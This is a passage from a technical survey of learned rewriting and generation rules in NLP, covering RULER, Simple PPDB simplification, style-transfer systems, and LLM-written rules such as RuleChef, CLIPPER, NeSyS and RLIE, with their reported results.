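To apply the rule, the program checks that a new sentence contains the fixed words on the left. It then takes the words between "makes" and "happen" as Z and copies them into the pattern on the right. "What makes volcanic eruption happen" becomes "what could be the reason of volcanic eruption". The slot Z can also hold a long phrase or a word that isn't in the corpus. Some rules have more than one slot. *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches* (Liu, Lu and Mou, 2023) gives one that turns "what are the differences between X and Y" into "how do Y and X differ".

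The hard part is deciding which words become slots. Both sentences contain "tornado" and "what". If the program made both words slots, the rule would turn "Y makes Z happen" into "Y could be the reason of Z". It would rewrite "hard work makes success happen" as "hard work could be the reason of success", which makes a firm claim tentative. With no slots, the rule would apply only to this one question.

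### Rules over parsed sentences

Programs were learning rules of this kind long before neural language models. Chandrasekar and Srinivas (1996), in *Automatic Induction of Rules for Text Simplification*, considered it impractical to write simplification rules by hand for every subject area, so they induced them from annotated examples. Their program partially parsed the sentences, recording phrases and the grammatical links between words, and then generalised over those structures.

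Angrosh, Nomoto and Siddharthan (2014), in *Lexico-syntactic text simplification and compression with typed dependencies*, learned rewriting rules from about 140,000 pairs of sentences from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia. One sentence reads "It was the second most intensive storm on the planet in 1989", and its simpler partner has "strongest" in place of "most intensive". A parser turns each sentence into a set of links between words. The resulting rule deletes the links found only in the first sentence, from "most" to "intensive" and from "intensive" to "storm", and inserts the link found only in the second, from "strongest" to "storm".

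The rule keeps "storm" as a condition for good reason: the most intensive course at a university isn't the strongest one. The system can relax such a condition by also accepting related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or by dropping it where the substitution doesn't depend on context. Either change lets the rule apply more often but can also produce more errors.

Links let a rule work across intervening words. One learned rule replaces "described as" with "called", and it handles both "Coulter was described as a polemicist" and "Coulter has described herself as a polemicist". Flat word patterns would need a separate rule for each. Angrosh and colleagues combined their 5,172 learned rules with 278 hand-written ones for changes in syntax, which the learned systems of the time handled badly. For example, turning "trains are liked by John" into "John likes trains" requires a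 new verb form that agrees with "John".

### How RULER learns its rules

RULER, a system by Liu, Lei and colleagues, uses flat word patterns and trains a neural network, the rule learner, to choose the slots. The rule learner reads both sentences of a pair and tags each word of the paraphrase "hold" or "symbolize". In the tornado example, it tags the first six words "hold" and the seventh "symbolize". An alignment step then finds "tornado" in the source sentence and puts the slot there as well. A seven-word paraphrase has only 2^7 = 128 possible tag sequences, whereas writing out a rule word by word would require searching the whole vocabulary at every position.

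Nobody has labelled the correct tags, so RULER judges them by the rule they produce. It calculates a score for how generalisable the rule is by multiplying two numbers:

S(r) = min(n/16, 1) × u(r).

Here n is the number of training sentences that rule r matches, and the breadth score reaches its maximum of 1 at 16 matches. The second number, u(r), is the share of sentences on which the rule helps, measured on a sample of up to 16 of the sentences it matches. For each sampled sentence, a separate paraphrasing network predicts the human paraphrase first from the source sentence alone and then from the source sentence together with the rule's output. The network's loss is higher when it assigns the human paraphrase a lower probability, and the rule counts as helpful if its output reduces that loss by more than 0.2. A rule that matches eight sentences and helps on six of them scores 0.5 × 0.75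 = 0.375, while one that matches thousands but helps on only half the sample scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The rule learner trains on these scores with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. It samples a sequence of tags, RULER builds and scores the rule, and the algorithm adjusts the network in the direction

S(r) ∇ log π(O | X, Y),

where π is the probability that the network gives to the tags O for source X and paraphrase Y. Tags that lead to high-scoring rules therefore become more likely. Because RULER has to test every candidate rule on other sentences, training took about eight days.

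RULER applies the highest-scoring rule that matches a new sentence. A second paraphrasing network takes the original and transformed sentences and writes the final version. It can fix awkward phrases such as "the reason of tornado". Liu and colleagues trained this network on triples consisting of a source sentence, the rule's output and the human paraphrase.

RULER keeps every rule that scores above zero, which is a very low threshold. A rule exactly reproduces the human paraphrase in the pair it came from, so it will almost always count as helpful there. A rule that matches nothing else still scores 1/16, so RULER keeps it even though it is only a memorised example. If no better rule matches its source sentence, the second network trains with the correct answer among its inputs, which it won't have for new sentences.

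### What RULER's rules contributed

Liu and colleagues tested RULER on about 140,000 pairs of questions from the site Quora and 2.3 million from Wikianswers. They chose questions because fewer kinds of rule are possible, and because two questions are clearly paraphrases if they have the same answer. Their main measure, iBLEU, rewards overlap with the human paraphrase and penalises overlap with the source:

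iBLEU = 0.7 × BLEU(output, human paraphrase) − 0.3 × BLEU(output, source).

The strongest competitor was SEPARATOR, a neural paraphraser whose design is the basis for RULER's second network. The last two columns show each system's results when it was trained on one site and then paraphrased questions from the other.

| System | Quora | Wikianswers | Wikianswers to Quora | Quora to Wikianswers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
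| Copying the source | −7.17 | −4.03 | −7.17 | −4.03 |
| Rules from simple word matching | 3.42 | 8.35 | – | – |
| SEPARATOR | 5.48 | 14.84 | 1.78 | 6.09 |
| RULER | 5.86 | 15.07 | 2.57 | 6.15 |

RULER's gains over SEPARATOR are small. Liu and colleagues argue that rules allow changes to the whole sentence, whereas neural paraphrasers tend to alter a word or two. Some of their examples show this, but the average overlap with the source does not. Calculated back from the formula, that overlap was about 15.5 for RULER and 15.2 for SEPARATOR on Quora, and about 35.4 for both on Wikianswers. RULER scored higher because its output was closer to the human paraphrases. Human raters likewise judged its output closer in meaning than SEPARATOR's but less different in wording.

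Both systems lost more than half their score on an unfamiliar site. Liu and colleagues suggest that RULER did better because some rules apply on both sites. RULER's lead of 0.79 points on Quora fits that explanation, but its lead of 0.06 on Wikianswers is too small to support it.

They also removed the rules in stages. Removing them at test time lowered the Quora score from 5.86 to 5.69, and removing them from training as well lowered it to 5.48, the same as SEPARATOR's. More than half of the small gain therefore remained when the network received no rules at test time, and for that part of the gain a reader has no matched rule to inspect. The version with simple word matching scored lower than SEPARATOR, so if its second network was otherwise the same, using badly chosen rules gave worse results than using no rules.

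RULER predates current language models, and its competitors were much smaller networks built for paraphrasing. A current model can reword a question fluently without RULER. The scoring method may stay useful longer, because it measures whether a human-readable rule helps a network whose workings people can't interpret, and it does not require the network to be small.

### Choosing between competing paraphrase rules

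Neural sentence simplifiers learn common substitutions well but tend to treat rare ones as noise. To supply the rare ones, *Integrating Transformer and Paraphrase Rules for Sentence Simplification* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2018) uses Simple PPDB, an existing database of 4.5 million paraphrase rules, each with a grammatical type and a weight. Pavlick and Callison-Burch, in *Simple PPDB*, learned the weights by training a supervised model to score how well one phrase in each rule simplifies the other.

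For "recipient", the database lists the replacements "have receive" with a weight of 0.996, "winner" with 0.755, "receiver" with 0.587 and "host" with 0.469. "Have receive" is typed as a verb phrase and would make nonsense in place of a noun. "Winner" suits the recipient of the Kate Greenaway medal, a British prize for children's book illustration, but not the recipient of a kidney. Because the weights are fixed, "winner" has a weight of 0.755 in both cases.

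One of the two ways Zhao and colleagues tried using the rules was to change the training loss. If the model writes "recipient" where the rule requires "winner", the extra loss is −0.755 × log P(winner), which raises the probability of "winner". If the model writes "winner", the extra loss is 0.755 × log P(recipient), which lowers the probability of "recipient". This is a soft rule, and after training it is part of the network's weights.

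The other method gives each rule an entry in a separate memory. The entry holds one vector that averages the contexts in which the model has used the rule, and another that represents the replacement word. When the model reaches "recipient", it compares the current context with the stored ones, and the closest matches influence the next word most. A sentence about a medal should therefore favour "winner", however the database ranks it.

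The models trained on 296,402 sentence pairs from Wikipedia. The main test used 356 sentences, each with eight human simplifications. SARI measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the words a system adds, deletes and keeps agree with the human versions. Precision is the share of the system's word substitutions that also appear in the human versions, and recall is the share of the human substitutions that the system made.

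| Model | SARI | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without rules | 38.84 | – | – |
| Rules in the loss | 39.26 | 13.1 | 21.3 |
| Rules in the memory | 39.81 | 18.0 | 25.5 |
| Both | 40.42 | 16.3 | 30.4 |
| Earlier statistical system with a paraphrase database | 39.96 | 13.3 | 29.0 |

The memory improved precision, as expected if it helps the model choose by context. But even the best setting, which used both methods and a wider search for the most probable sentence, reached only 19.5%, so about four in five substitutions matched nothing that any of the eight people had written. Some were probably acceptable, so the true error rate is lower, but a database of 4.5 million rules clearly offers many substitutions that don't fit.

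### Describing a style by its counts

Paired sentences, such as philosophical sentences rewritten as science fiction, are scarce for most styles. In *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019) avoided the need for pairs by describing a sentence's style with 17 counts, including counts of each kind of pronoun, conjunctions, prepositions, negations, punctuation marks and subordinate clauses. The approach comes from stylometry, the statistical study of authorship, where small words like pronouns and prepositions identify writers surprisingly well. A classifier could tell gothic novels, philosophy and pulp science fiction apart 75% of the time even after Gero and colleagues replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a label for its part of speech.

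For each training sentence, their program records the counts and deletes the words on its lists, such as "she", "the" and "not". A neural network then learns to rebuild the sentence from the remaining content words and the counts. To change a sentence's style, the program looks in the target genre for a sentence with the same length and the same numbers of nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives. It then gives the network that sentence's counts and the original sentence's content words.

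An operator can read and change these settings, but the network's output often doesn't match them. When Gero and colleagues changed one count by up to three, the output had exactly the requested number 94% of the time for conjunctions and 24% of the time for subordinate clauses. For each count, at most 24% of the changes left all the other counts the same.

Gero and colleagues generated 16 versions of each sentence, used a style classifier to pick the best, and report that these outputs fooled the same classifier 84% of the time. The network's own top choice fooled it only 38% of the time, and a simpler model with one setting per genre did so 43% of the time. Three doctoral students in English literature named the intended genre for 17% to 24% of the rewritten sentences, below the 33% expected from guessing, because they were reacting to content. A vampire still suggests a gothic novel when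 the grammar comes from science fiction, which Gero and colleagues call the "vampires in space" problem.

Keeping the content words fixed also failed to preserve the meaning. "The desire for exclusive markets is one of the most potent causes of war" became, in gothic style, a sentence that starts "i am a desire of your exclusive markets" and ends with "your war in me". The output keeps all the content words but loses the original claim, partly because the list of style features includes words that carry meaning. In another example, "a little while, and all this will appear a dream" turned into "he wasn't a little while all he could appear in the dream", which adds a man and a negation. These outputs were hand-picked, so typical ones may well have been worse.

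### ZeroStylus: patterns for a large model to follow

Large language models solved most of the fluency problem but have trouble with long texts. In *Implementing Long Text Style Transfer with LLMs*, Wu and Deng (2025) found that a model asked to restyle a long passage often changes the opening paragraphs and leaves the rest nearly untouched. Their system, ZeroStylus, has the model restyle the text piece by piece, using patterns taken from reference documents.

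ZeroStylus first turns every sentence of the reference documents into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its wording and structure. A clustering algorithm groups similar embeddings, and the centre of each group becomes a sentence template. ZeroStylus also builds paragraph templates from the embeddings of all the sentences in a paragraph, adding a new template only if it differs enough from those already stored. To rewrite a paragraph, the system finds the nearest template for each sentence and for the paragraph. A large model rewrites the sentences one at a time using both templates, then revises the paragraph so that the sentences connect.

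Wu and Deng tested this on 500 passages from academic papers, averaging results from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All scores run from 0 to 10.

| Text | Style | Content | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 4.04 | 7.70 | 5.83 |
| Reference text | 8.10 | 3.85 | 6.20 |
| Single direct prompt | 6.42 | 7.34 | 6.34 |
| Sentence-level imitation only | 7.62 | 5.91 | 6.32 |
| Sentence and paragraph templates | 7.39 | 7.04 | 6.26 |

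In the first two rows, an unchanged text scores only 7.70 for content, even though it keeps all of it, and a text about something else scores 3.85. On a scale between those two scores, imitating sentences alone kept about 54% of the content, the full system 83% and the direct prompt 91%. Paragraph templates therefore recovered most of the content that sentence-by-sentence rewriting lost, perhaps because they preserved links such as contrast and progression. On style, the direct prompt covered about 59% of the distance from the source to the reference, and the full system about 83%. The full system's style score is probably inflated, because it compares embeddings from the same encoder that ZeroStylus uses to pick its templates.

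### Whether such patterns are still rules

RULER's patterns are symbolic in the same sense as the ban on "cheap", because a person can read and edit them. A ZeroStylus template, as the formulas define it, is an average of embeddings, so a person can't read it directly but could describe what the sentences in its cluster share. The same is true of the states of Local RetoMaton. Wu and Deng also mention extracting recurring logical expressions. If the system stored those as text, such as "although X, we find Y", a person could read and edit them, but the model could still fail to follow them, as with any instruction in a prompt.

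Gero and colleagues' counts are an intermediate case. Each count is readable, but it is a target for the output and doesn't specify how to change the source to reach it.

A system can also learn to rewrite sentences without using explicit rules. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes InMyStyle, which learns to restore a user's own style to text that an AI has edited. It creates sentence pairs by having three small models paraphrase the user's paragraphs, then trains LoRA adapters to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. It uses readable rules only to prepare the data, when a program sometimes replaces common words with stock machine phrasing, such as "use" with "utilize". The adapter learns the reverse substitution from the examples.

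### Where rewriting rules fail

A rule can match a sentence but reword it badly. Replacing "described as" with "called" works when someone is described as a polemicist, but it would turn "the thief was described as tall" into "the thief was called tall". Sometimes the error comes from the corpus. One of RULER's rules turns "How do i become Z? What do they do" into "What is the best way to be Z". When applied to a question about investment bankers, it drops the second half. The score doesn't penalize this omission because it measures agreement with the human paraphrase, which presumably covered only how to get the job.

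When several rules match, RULER always uses the one with the highest overall score, whatever fills the slot. Suppose one rule turns "how do i become Z" into "what is the best way to be Z", and another turns it into "what causes someone to be Z". If most of the training questions are about careers, the first rule scores higher, and "how do i become dehydrated" becomes "what is the best way to be dehydrated", even when the person asking wants to know the cause. Zhao and colleagues' memory reduces this problem by using the context. A restriction on the slot would be easier to inspect. GPROJ's slots accept only declared names of a suitable kind, and a rewriting rule could similarly accept only occupations, if a program could recognise them reliably.

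The network that polishes the result is another source of error. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the rule produces "what could be the reason of volcanic eruption", and the network changes this to "what is the primary reason of volcanic eruption", which asks for the main cause instead of a possible one. In the investment banker example, the network changed too little. It received the full original question, including "What do they do", but returned the rule's shortened version unchanged. A mask could force the network to keep the rule's fixed words, but it would also preserve "the reason of", the kind of awkward phrase the network is meant to fix.

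Edits made by stronger models still need checking. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) observe that language models tend to scatter edits across a text and noticeably change its meaning, while people group dependent changes into self-contained edits that preserve the meaning. They trained a model to propose edits sentence by sentence so that a writer can accept or reject each one, though the writer still can't see a general rule behind them.

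## Having language models write the rules

ILASP can only select from candidate rules that a person has defined, and RULER can only select which words of a sentence to keep and which to replace with slots. A language model can write a rule in ordinary code or plain English, and can use knowledge of the subject from its training data. It can also write a rule that sounds sensible but fails on real data, so most systems use a loop, as Autogrammar does for grammars. The model proposes rules from examples, a program tests them, and the model revises the ones that fail. The rules that pass stay fixed once the system is in use.

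### Why the tests matter

Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, measured what the parts of this loop contribute. They had a language model write text patterns to find personal information in court decisions. One pattern finds case numbers by matching "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits. The system sets aside a fifth of the labelled examples. After each round, it groups the rules' mistakes by type, such as missed items and false alarms, and shows the model a sample of each. The system keeps a change only if, on the examples set aside, precision rises or F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) does not fall. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

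| Procedure | Dates, quantities and codes | Names, places, professions and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in one pass | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| Rules revised, without the test | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Rules revised, with the test | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Without the test, the model increasingly wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had just seen, and its rules for dates and codes got worse. A rule can still do well on a small test set and fail on new documents. One pattern for quantities was right both times it matched a held-out example, but on new documents it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. When rules conflict, RuleChef therefore ranks them by the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of precision. At the usual 95% level, a rule that was right twice out of two scores 0.34, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 scores 0.89.

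Another option is to request one rule at a time. CLIPPER, the system in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), does this and reweights the training examples after each rule. Suppose that, among the examples a rule covers, those it gets right have a total weight of 0.3 and those it gets wrong have a total weight of 0.1. CLIPPER gives the rule a confidence of ½ ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.55. It then multiplies the weights of the examples the rule got right by e^(−0.55) and the weights of those it got wrong by e^(0.55). Both groups now weigh about 0.17, so adding the same rule again would gain nothing, and the next prompt focuses on the examples the rules still get wrong.

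With 1,200 training examples, a model that wrote rules one at a time had an average error of 22.4% on seven classification tasks, compared with 24.8% when the same model wrote all its rules at once. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the procedure matters more than the model. This is less clear with 250 examples, where writing rules one at a time reduced the error by only 0.7 points, while the best and worst of six models differed by 1.5 points.

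### A Python program that writes sentences

RuleChef and CLIPPER label texts or extract information from them, while Lango and Dušek use the loop to build a program that produces text. The program takes a set of database facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. From (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), it might produce "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." Lango and Dušek give the agents that build the program the facts but no human-written sentences.

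Each agent is a language model with its own instructions. A "test engineer" invents sets of facts until every relation in the database appears in at least three tests. An "architect" decides which functions the program needs, and an "engineer" writes them one by one. An "evaluator" runs the program and uses Llama 3.3 to judge whether each output expresses its input correctly, stopping after five failures. An "analyst" then either sends particular functions back to the engineer or asks the architect for a new design. The process ends when the program passes every test or reaches a limit of 25 rounds (10 for GPT-4.1). Lango and Dušek repeated the process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests.

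The agents wrote 16 programs for WebNLG, a standard collection of such facts with matching sentences. Each program covers one topic, and the average length is 168 lines. A typical program groups the facts by subject, turns each group into a clause, and then joins and smooths the clauses. Lango and Dušek compared the programs with BART, a small neural model that they fine-tuned on human-written sentences, and with Llama 3.3 70B, which received only a prompt. Six experts checked 100 outputs from each system.

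| WebNLG result | BART | Llama 3.3 | Programs by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 36.2 | 39.3 |
| Major unsupported content | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Minor unsupported content, such as misspelt names | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Missing facts | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical text | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Time for the whole test set | 249 s on a GPU | 6,360 s on a GPU | 7 s on a CPU |

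The most important result is that none of the 100 outputs contained unsupported content, although the true rate could be as high as about 3%. These programs contain no neural model that could add a plausible detail, but a badly written template could still state something false, and would do so every time it ran.

The second dataset, OpenDialKG, pairs facts with lines of dialogue. Llama 3.3 judged the outputs and found unsupported facts in 1.3% of the GPT-4.1 program's, 3.0% of Llama's and 5.2% of BART's. It found missing facts in 2.2%, 6.3% and 13.9%, respectively. It judged 92.3% of the program's outputs grammatical, compared with 98.5% of Llama's and 50.2% of BART's. These figures are weaker evidence than the experts' judgements, because Llama was grading its own outputs and those of a program built to satisfy it.

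BART's BLEU score on OpenDialKG was 93.7, against 31.4 for the program and 20.4 for Llama. Lango and Dušek attribute this to BART's training on the original sentences. But people can phrase a line of dialogue in many ways, so a nearly perfect score suggests that many test lines closely resembled training lines.

Writing a good program seems to take a stronger model than writing good sentences. When Llama 3.3 wrote the WebNLG programs, their output scored 28.6 BLEU, compared with 36.2 when the model wrote the sentences itself. Replacing the architect's design with a fixed one made by a human also worsened the results on all four automatic measures.

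The programs had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. On a version of the data with swapped names, the judge found 51.7% of the GPT-4.1 programs' outputs grammatical, compared with 81.8% of Llama's. The programs added unsupported facts less often, in 6.9% of cases compared with 20.9% for Llama. Some of the programs crashed because the new data used a different date format.

A person can find and fix such faults. Lango and Dušek showed two software engineers 25 outputs with one word highlighted in each, and asked which line of code had produced it. The engineers found the right line every time, in 9.6 seconds on average. They also repaired all the omissions the experts had found, nearly always within five minutes each. The earlier system by Warczyński and colleagues would be much harder to maintain, since it needed more than 113,000 templates for the same dataset.

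### Prolog rules with a human reviewer

The agents that wrote these programs relied on automatic tests. Simonazzi and Dal Palù's *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems* describes a system, presented in June 2026, in which a person reviews each rule instead. The system extends an existing program written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program represents a message as a tree and rewrites the tree in stages, from abstract meaning to sentence structure, words and word endings. Each rule specifies a language, a stage, the kind of tree it accepts and one or more trees that can replace it. The alternatives multiply across stages, so if one stage offers three versions and two later stages offer two each, the program can express the message in twelve ways.

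Language models help write new rules in three steps. In one example, a "writer" produces the sentences "I have been studying English for five years" and "They have been living in this city since 2010". A "planner" infers that English uses "for" with durations and "since" with starting points. A "developer" turns this into a Prolog rule that chooses "for" if the tree contains a unit of time, such as a week or a year, and "since" if it contains a date. The reviewer can correct the result of any step before the rule enters the program.

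Another rule offers alternatives to "the first series is greater than the second". One version uses the verb "surpasses", and another swaps the two series and changes "greater" to "smaller". This rule also shows why review is necessary, because the printed code exchanges "greater" and "smaller" when it swaps the two things but leaves any other comparison unchanged. That works for "equal", but unless an earlier condition excludes such cases, it would turn "A is faster than B" into "B is faster than A".

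Simonazzi and Dal Palù report that the new rules significantly increased the number of different sentences the program could produce, but they give no counts. The language model costs they report add up to about 2.2 euro cents for the "for" and "since" task and between 2.1 and 2.5 euro cents for a task like the comparison rule. The reviewer's time probably costs far more, but they did not measure it or the share of proposed rules that the reviewer rejected. The method could plausibly save work, since checking a rule is often quicker than writing one, but the experiments don't establish that it does.

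Once a rule is in the program, the language model has no further role. The program records every rule it applies, so a reader can trace a finished sentence back to the original message.

### NeSyS: rules that change a model's ranking

Rules can also work alongside a neural model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, describe NeSyS, a system that predicts what will happen after an action, such as which page a web shop will show after a click. The predictions are texts. A language model gives each candidate text i a probability p_i, and a set of Python functions, the rules, score it. A score of 1 means that the candidate looks right, −1 that it looks wrong, and 0 that the rule doesn't apply. NeSyS combines the scores e_ij using a learned weight w_j for each rule and adjusts the model's probability:

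E_i = Σ_j w_j e_ij

p̃_i = p_i exp(γE_i), where γ = 1 + max_k log p_k − min_k log p_k.

It then picks the candidate with the highest p̃. Suppose the model gives one page a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A rule of weight 1 scores the first page −1 and doesn't apply to the second. Here γ is 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2, so the first page's value falls to 0.9 × e^(−3.2), or about 0.04. The second page stays at 0.1, which is now the highest value.

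Zhao and colleagues call this a soft penalty because it never reduces a candidate's probability to zero. However, γ is always larger than the widest gap between the model's log probabilities, so a candidate that leads by a full point in total rule score always beats its rival, however strongly the model prefers the rival. The rules therefore often act almost like hard rules, and the results fit this. With the smaller of two models, average accuracy was 82.7% for the formula above and 82.3% for a version that removed candidates with low rule scores. With γ fixed at 1, accuracy fell to 70.1%.

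NeSyS learns rules from recorded episodes. It groups the language model's mistakes on a development set, and GPT-5-mini writes a function to correct each group. A function stays only if it improves accuracy on that set, and GPT-5-mini can revise a failing function up to three times. The system then fine-tunes the small language model mainly on cases the rules don't cover. It keeps every training case on which no rule is active and samples the others with probability proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of active rules. After fine-tuning, it drops rules that have become harmful and writes new ones for the remaining mistakes.

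The number k only roughly indicates what the rules already handle, because a rule counts as active even if it gives the correct answer a negative score. In one final rule set for PlanCraft, an average of 33 of the 44 rules were active on the correct answer. But when a rule was active on a question, it favoured the correct answer only 26% of the time, favoured a wrong one 14% of the time, and made no difference in the rest.

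The three test environments are ScienceWorld (simple science tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft). The selected training data made up 45%, 60% and 35% of the total, respectively. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each method answered correctly, using Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 4B.

| Environment and model | All data, no rules | Selected data, no rules | Rules alone | Selected data, rules in the prompt | NeSyS |
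|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Llama | 64.4 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen | 68.3 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| WebShop, Llama | 47.5 | 45.9 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 92.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 47.3 | 46.1 | 90.8 | 46.2 | 92.6 |
| PlanCraft, Llama | 80.5 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 75.0 | 87.7 |
| PlanCraft, Qwen | 90.1 | 85.1 | 77.0 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

In five of the six cases, NeSyS beat training on all the data. The combination was most useful in ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, where it did clearly better than either part alone. In WebShop, the rules accounted for almost all of the performance.

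The large gap in WebShop may be partly due to Zhao and colleagues using answers written by Llama 3.2 1B as the wrong options. A language model that ranks options by probability tends to rank text written by a language model above text from a real web page. This could explain why both small models scored 0% on predicting search results, worse than guessing, even after fine-tuning.

In a smaller test without ready-made options, an agent shopped in 100 WebShop sessions with advice from a model that predicted the result of each possible click. Advice with the rules raised the agent's average reward from 0.276 to 0.328, while advice without them brought no improvement.

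Putting the rules in the prompt barely helped the fine-tuned models. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that also has rules in code, but the code returns a written explanation that the language model must take into account. When Zhao and colleagues imitated this with their two small models, average accuracy was only 49.0% and 56.5%. The original system completed 98% of the tasks in a simulated household, but Zhao and colleagues note that WALL-E's evaluations used much larger models. The disadvantage of written feedback may therefore be smaller with a model that follows instructions well.

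### RLIE: adding up the rules outside the prompt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, tested larger models on a similar question. Their rules are plain English sentences for sorting texts into two classes. One says, in effect, that tweets with more emotional language get more retweets. A language model writes the rules and then applies each one separately to every training text. Its verdict z is 1 for one class, −1 for the other, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. Logistic regression turns the verdicts into a probability:

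P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + Σ_j β_j z_j.

The weights β set how much each rule counts, and b is a constant. If b is 0 and two rules with weights of 1.2 and 0.4 predict opposite classes, s is 0.8 and the first rule's class gets a probability of 0.69. A penalty during training pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. In each round, the language model receives the 20 texts with the largest errors and proposes five new or revised rules. RLIE discards any rule that applies to fewer than a fifth of the training texts and keeps at most ten.

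Yang and colleagues then compared the formula with three prompts that asked the language model for the final answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over six tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and machine-written text.

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 73.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Prompt with rules | 70.8 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
| Prompt with rules and weights | 68.6 | 68.8 | 65.5 |
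| Prompt with rules, weights and the formula's answer | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

The formula did best on average with all three models, and adding the weights to the prompt made the results worse. Even when the prompt included the formula's answer, the model gave a different answer often enough to lower overall accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that language models are good at proposing rules but poor at weighing them, but their comparison doesn't fully separate weighing the rules from applying them. For the formula, the model considered each rule in a separate call, while the prompts made it apply up to ten rules at once. Giving it the separate verdicts along with the weights would have been a fairer test of its ability to weigh the rules.

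Some learned rule sets also required little weighing of one rule against another. One set, for predicting which of two headlines gets more clicks, had three rules with weights of 0.039, 0.005 and 0. Ignoring the constant, the first rule decides the prediction whenever it applies, and the second matters only when the first doesn't apply. On this task, DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well with the rules in the prompt (66.9%) as with the formula (67.0%).

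RLIE only classifies finished texts, but a text generator could use its score to choose among drafts, much as NeSyS chooses among candidate predictions, or to reject drafts below a threshold. The advice to apply rules separately and add up the results outside the prompt probably carries over, since NeSyS also did better that way. The accuracy figures may not carry over, because a classifier judges texts that somebody else has written, while a generator that keeps its highest-scoring draft will favour drafts that exploit flaws in the rules. For example, a rule that rewards surprising headlines may select one that is surprising because it is false. The score also can't serve directly as a token mask, because the model judges whole texts.

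### Who decides, and what happens without a rule

The four systems for which this choice matters most differ as follows.

| System | What determines the output | What a person can read | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lango and Dušek | A Python program | The whole program | A fact may go missing, or the program may crash |
| Simonazzi and Dal Palù | Prolog rules | The rules and a record of each step | The program loses a variant, or lacks words for part of the message |
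| NeSyS | The model's probabilities and the rules' scores | The rules and their weights | The model's first choice stands |
| RLIE | A weighted sum of the model's verdicts | The rules and their weights | The constant decides |

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of dividing the work of playing text-based games between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Python code. In the first, the model chooses a move and a function it wrote earlier checks whether the move is legal. If not, the model tries again. In the second, a program chooses every move by itself. On 16 single-player games, the average reward was 0.673 for the model alone, 0.745 with the checker and 0.870 for the program. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, which is much more expensive to run, scored 0.844. The program had an advantage in training because its feedback included the rewards and it was revised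 about 89 times on average, compared with about 15 for the checkers. Most writing tasks also lack a score as clear as a game's.

With the learned checkers, every move was legal in tests of all 145 games. This shows that the checkers are sound in practice, but not that they are complete, since a checker that allowed only one legal move per turn would also have a perfect record. Lou and colleagues' procedure revises a checker when it lets an illegal move through, but not when it blocks a legal one. A text checker that learned this way could become needlessly strict without anyone noticing.

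Readable rules don't always make a system's behaviour easy to predict. RLIE's rules are the easiest to read, since there are at most ten English sentences, but nobody can see why the model judged a headline surprising. NeSyS's rules are exact, but there are 36 on average for each combination of environment and model, totalling about 120 kilobytes of code. Some are also wrong on their own. For example, one PlanCraft rule slightly rewards a change that may be a mistake and relies on other rules to penalise it. A reader therefore has to add up the rewards and penalties from different rules, whereas Lango and Dušek's engineers could trace a word to a single line.

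The effect of missing rules depends on what handles the inputs that no rule covers. Kumar and colleagues tested RuleChef on customers' questions to a bank and found that its rules labelled only about half of them. With 100 or more training examples, its error stayed between 35% and 40%, whereas CLIPPER's fell to 8.0% with 200. In another mode, RuleChef learns from a language model's logged answers and sends any question that matches no rule back to that model, so low coverage mainly raises running costs. A café could likewise have a program write its ordinary listings and a language model write the unusual ones, but no learned rules would then catch the model's mistakes in the unusual listings.

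## Applying hard rules without distorting the model's choices

NeSyS and RLIE score texts that already exist. A mask works while the model is writing, so a program has to turn the rule into a list of allowed tokens at every step. If every list is correct, the text can't break the rule, but the model may write valid texts that it would rarely write without the mask.

### From a grammar to a mask

Programs that read code usually split the work between a lexer and a parser. The lexer groups characters into the grammar's terminals, such as numbers, names and brackets, and the parser checks their order. A language model divides text differently, so one of its tokens may be half a name, or a closing bracket and the comma after it.

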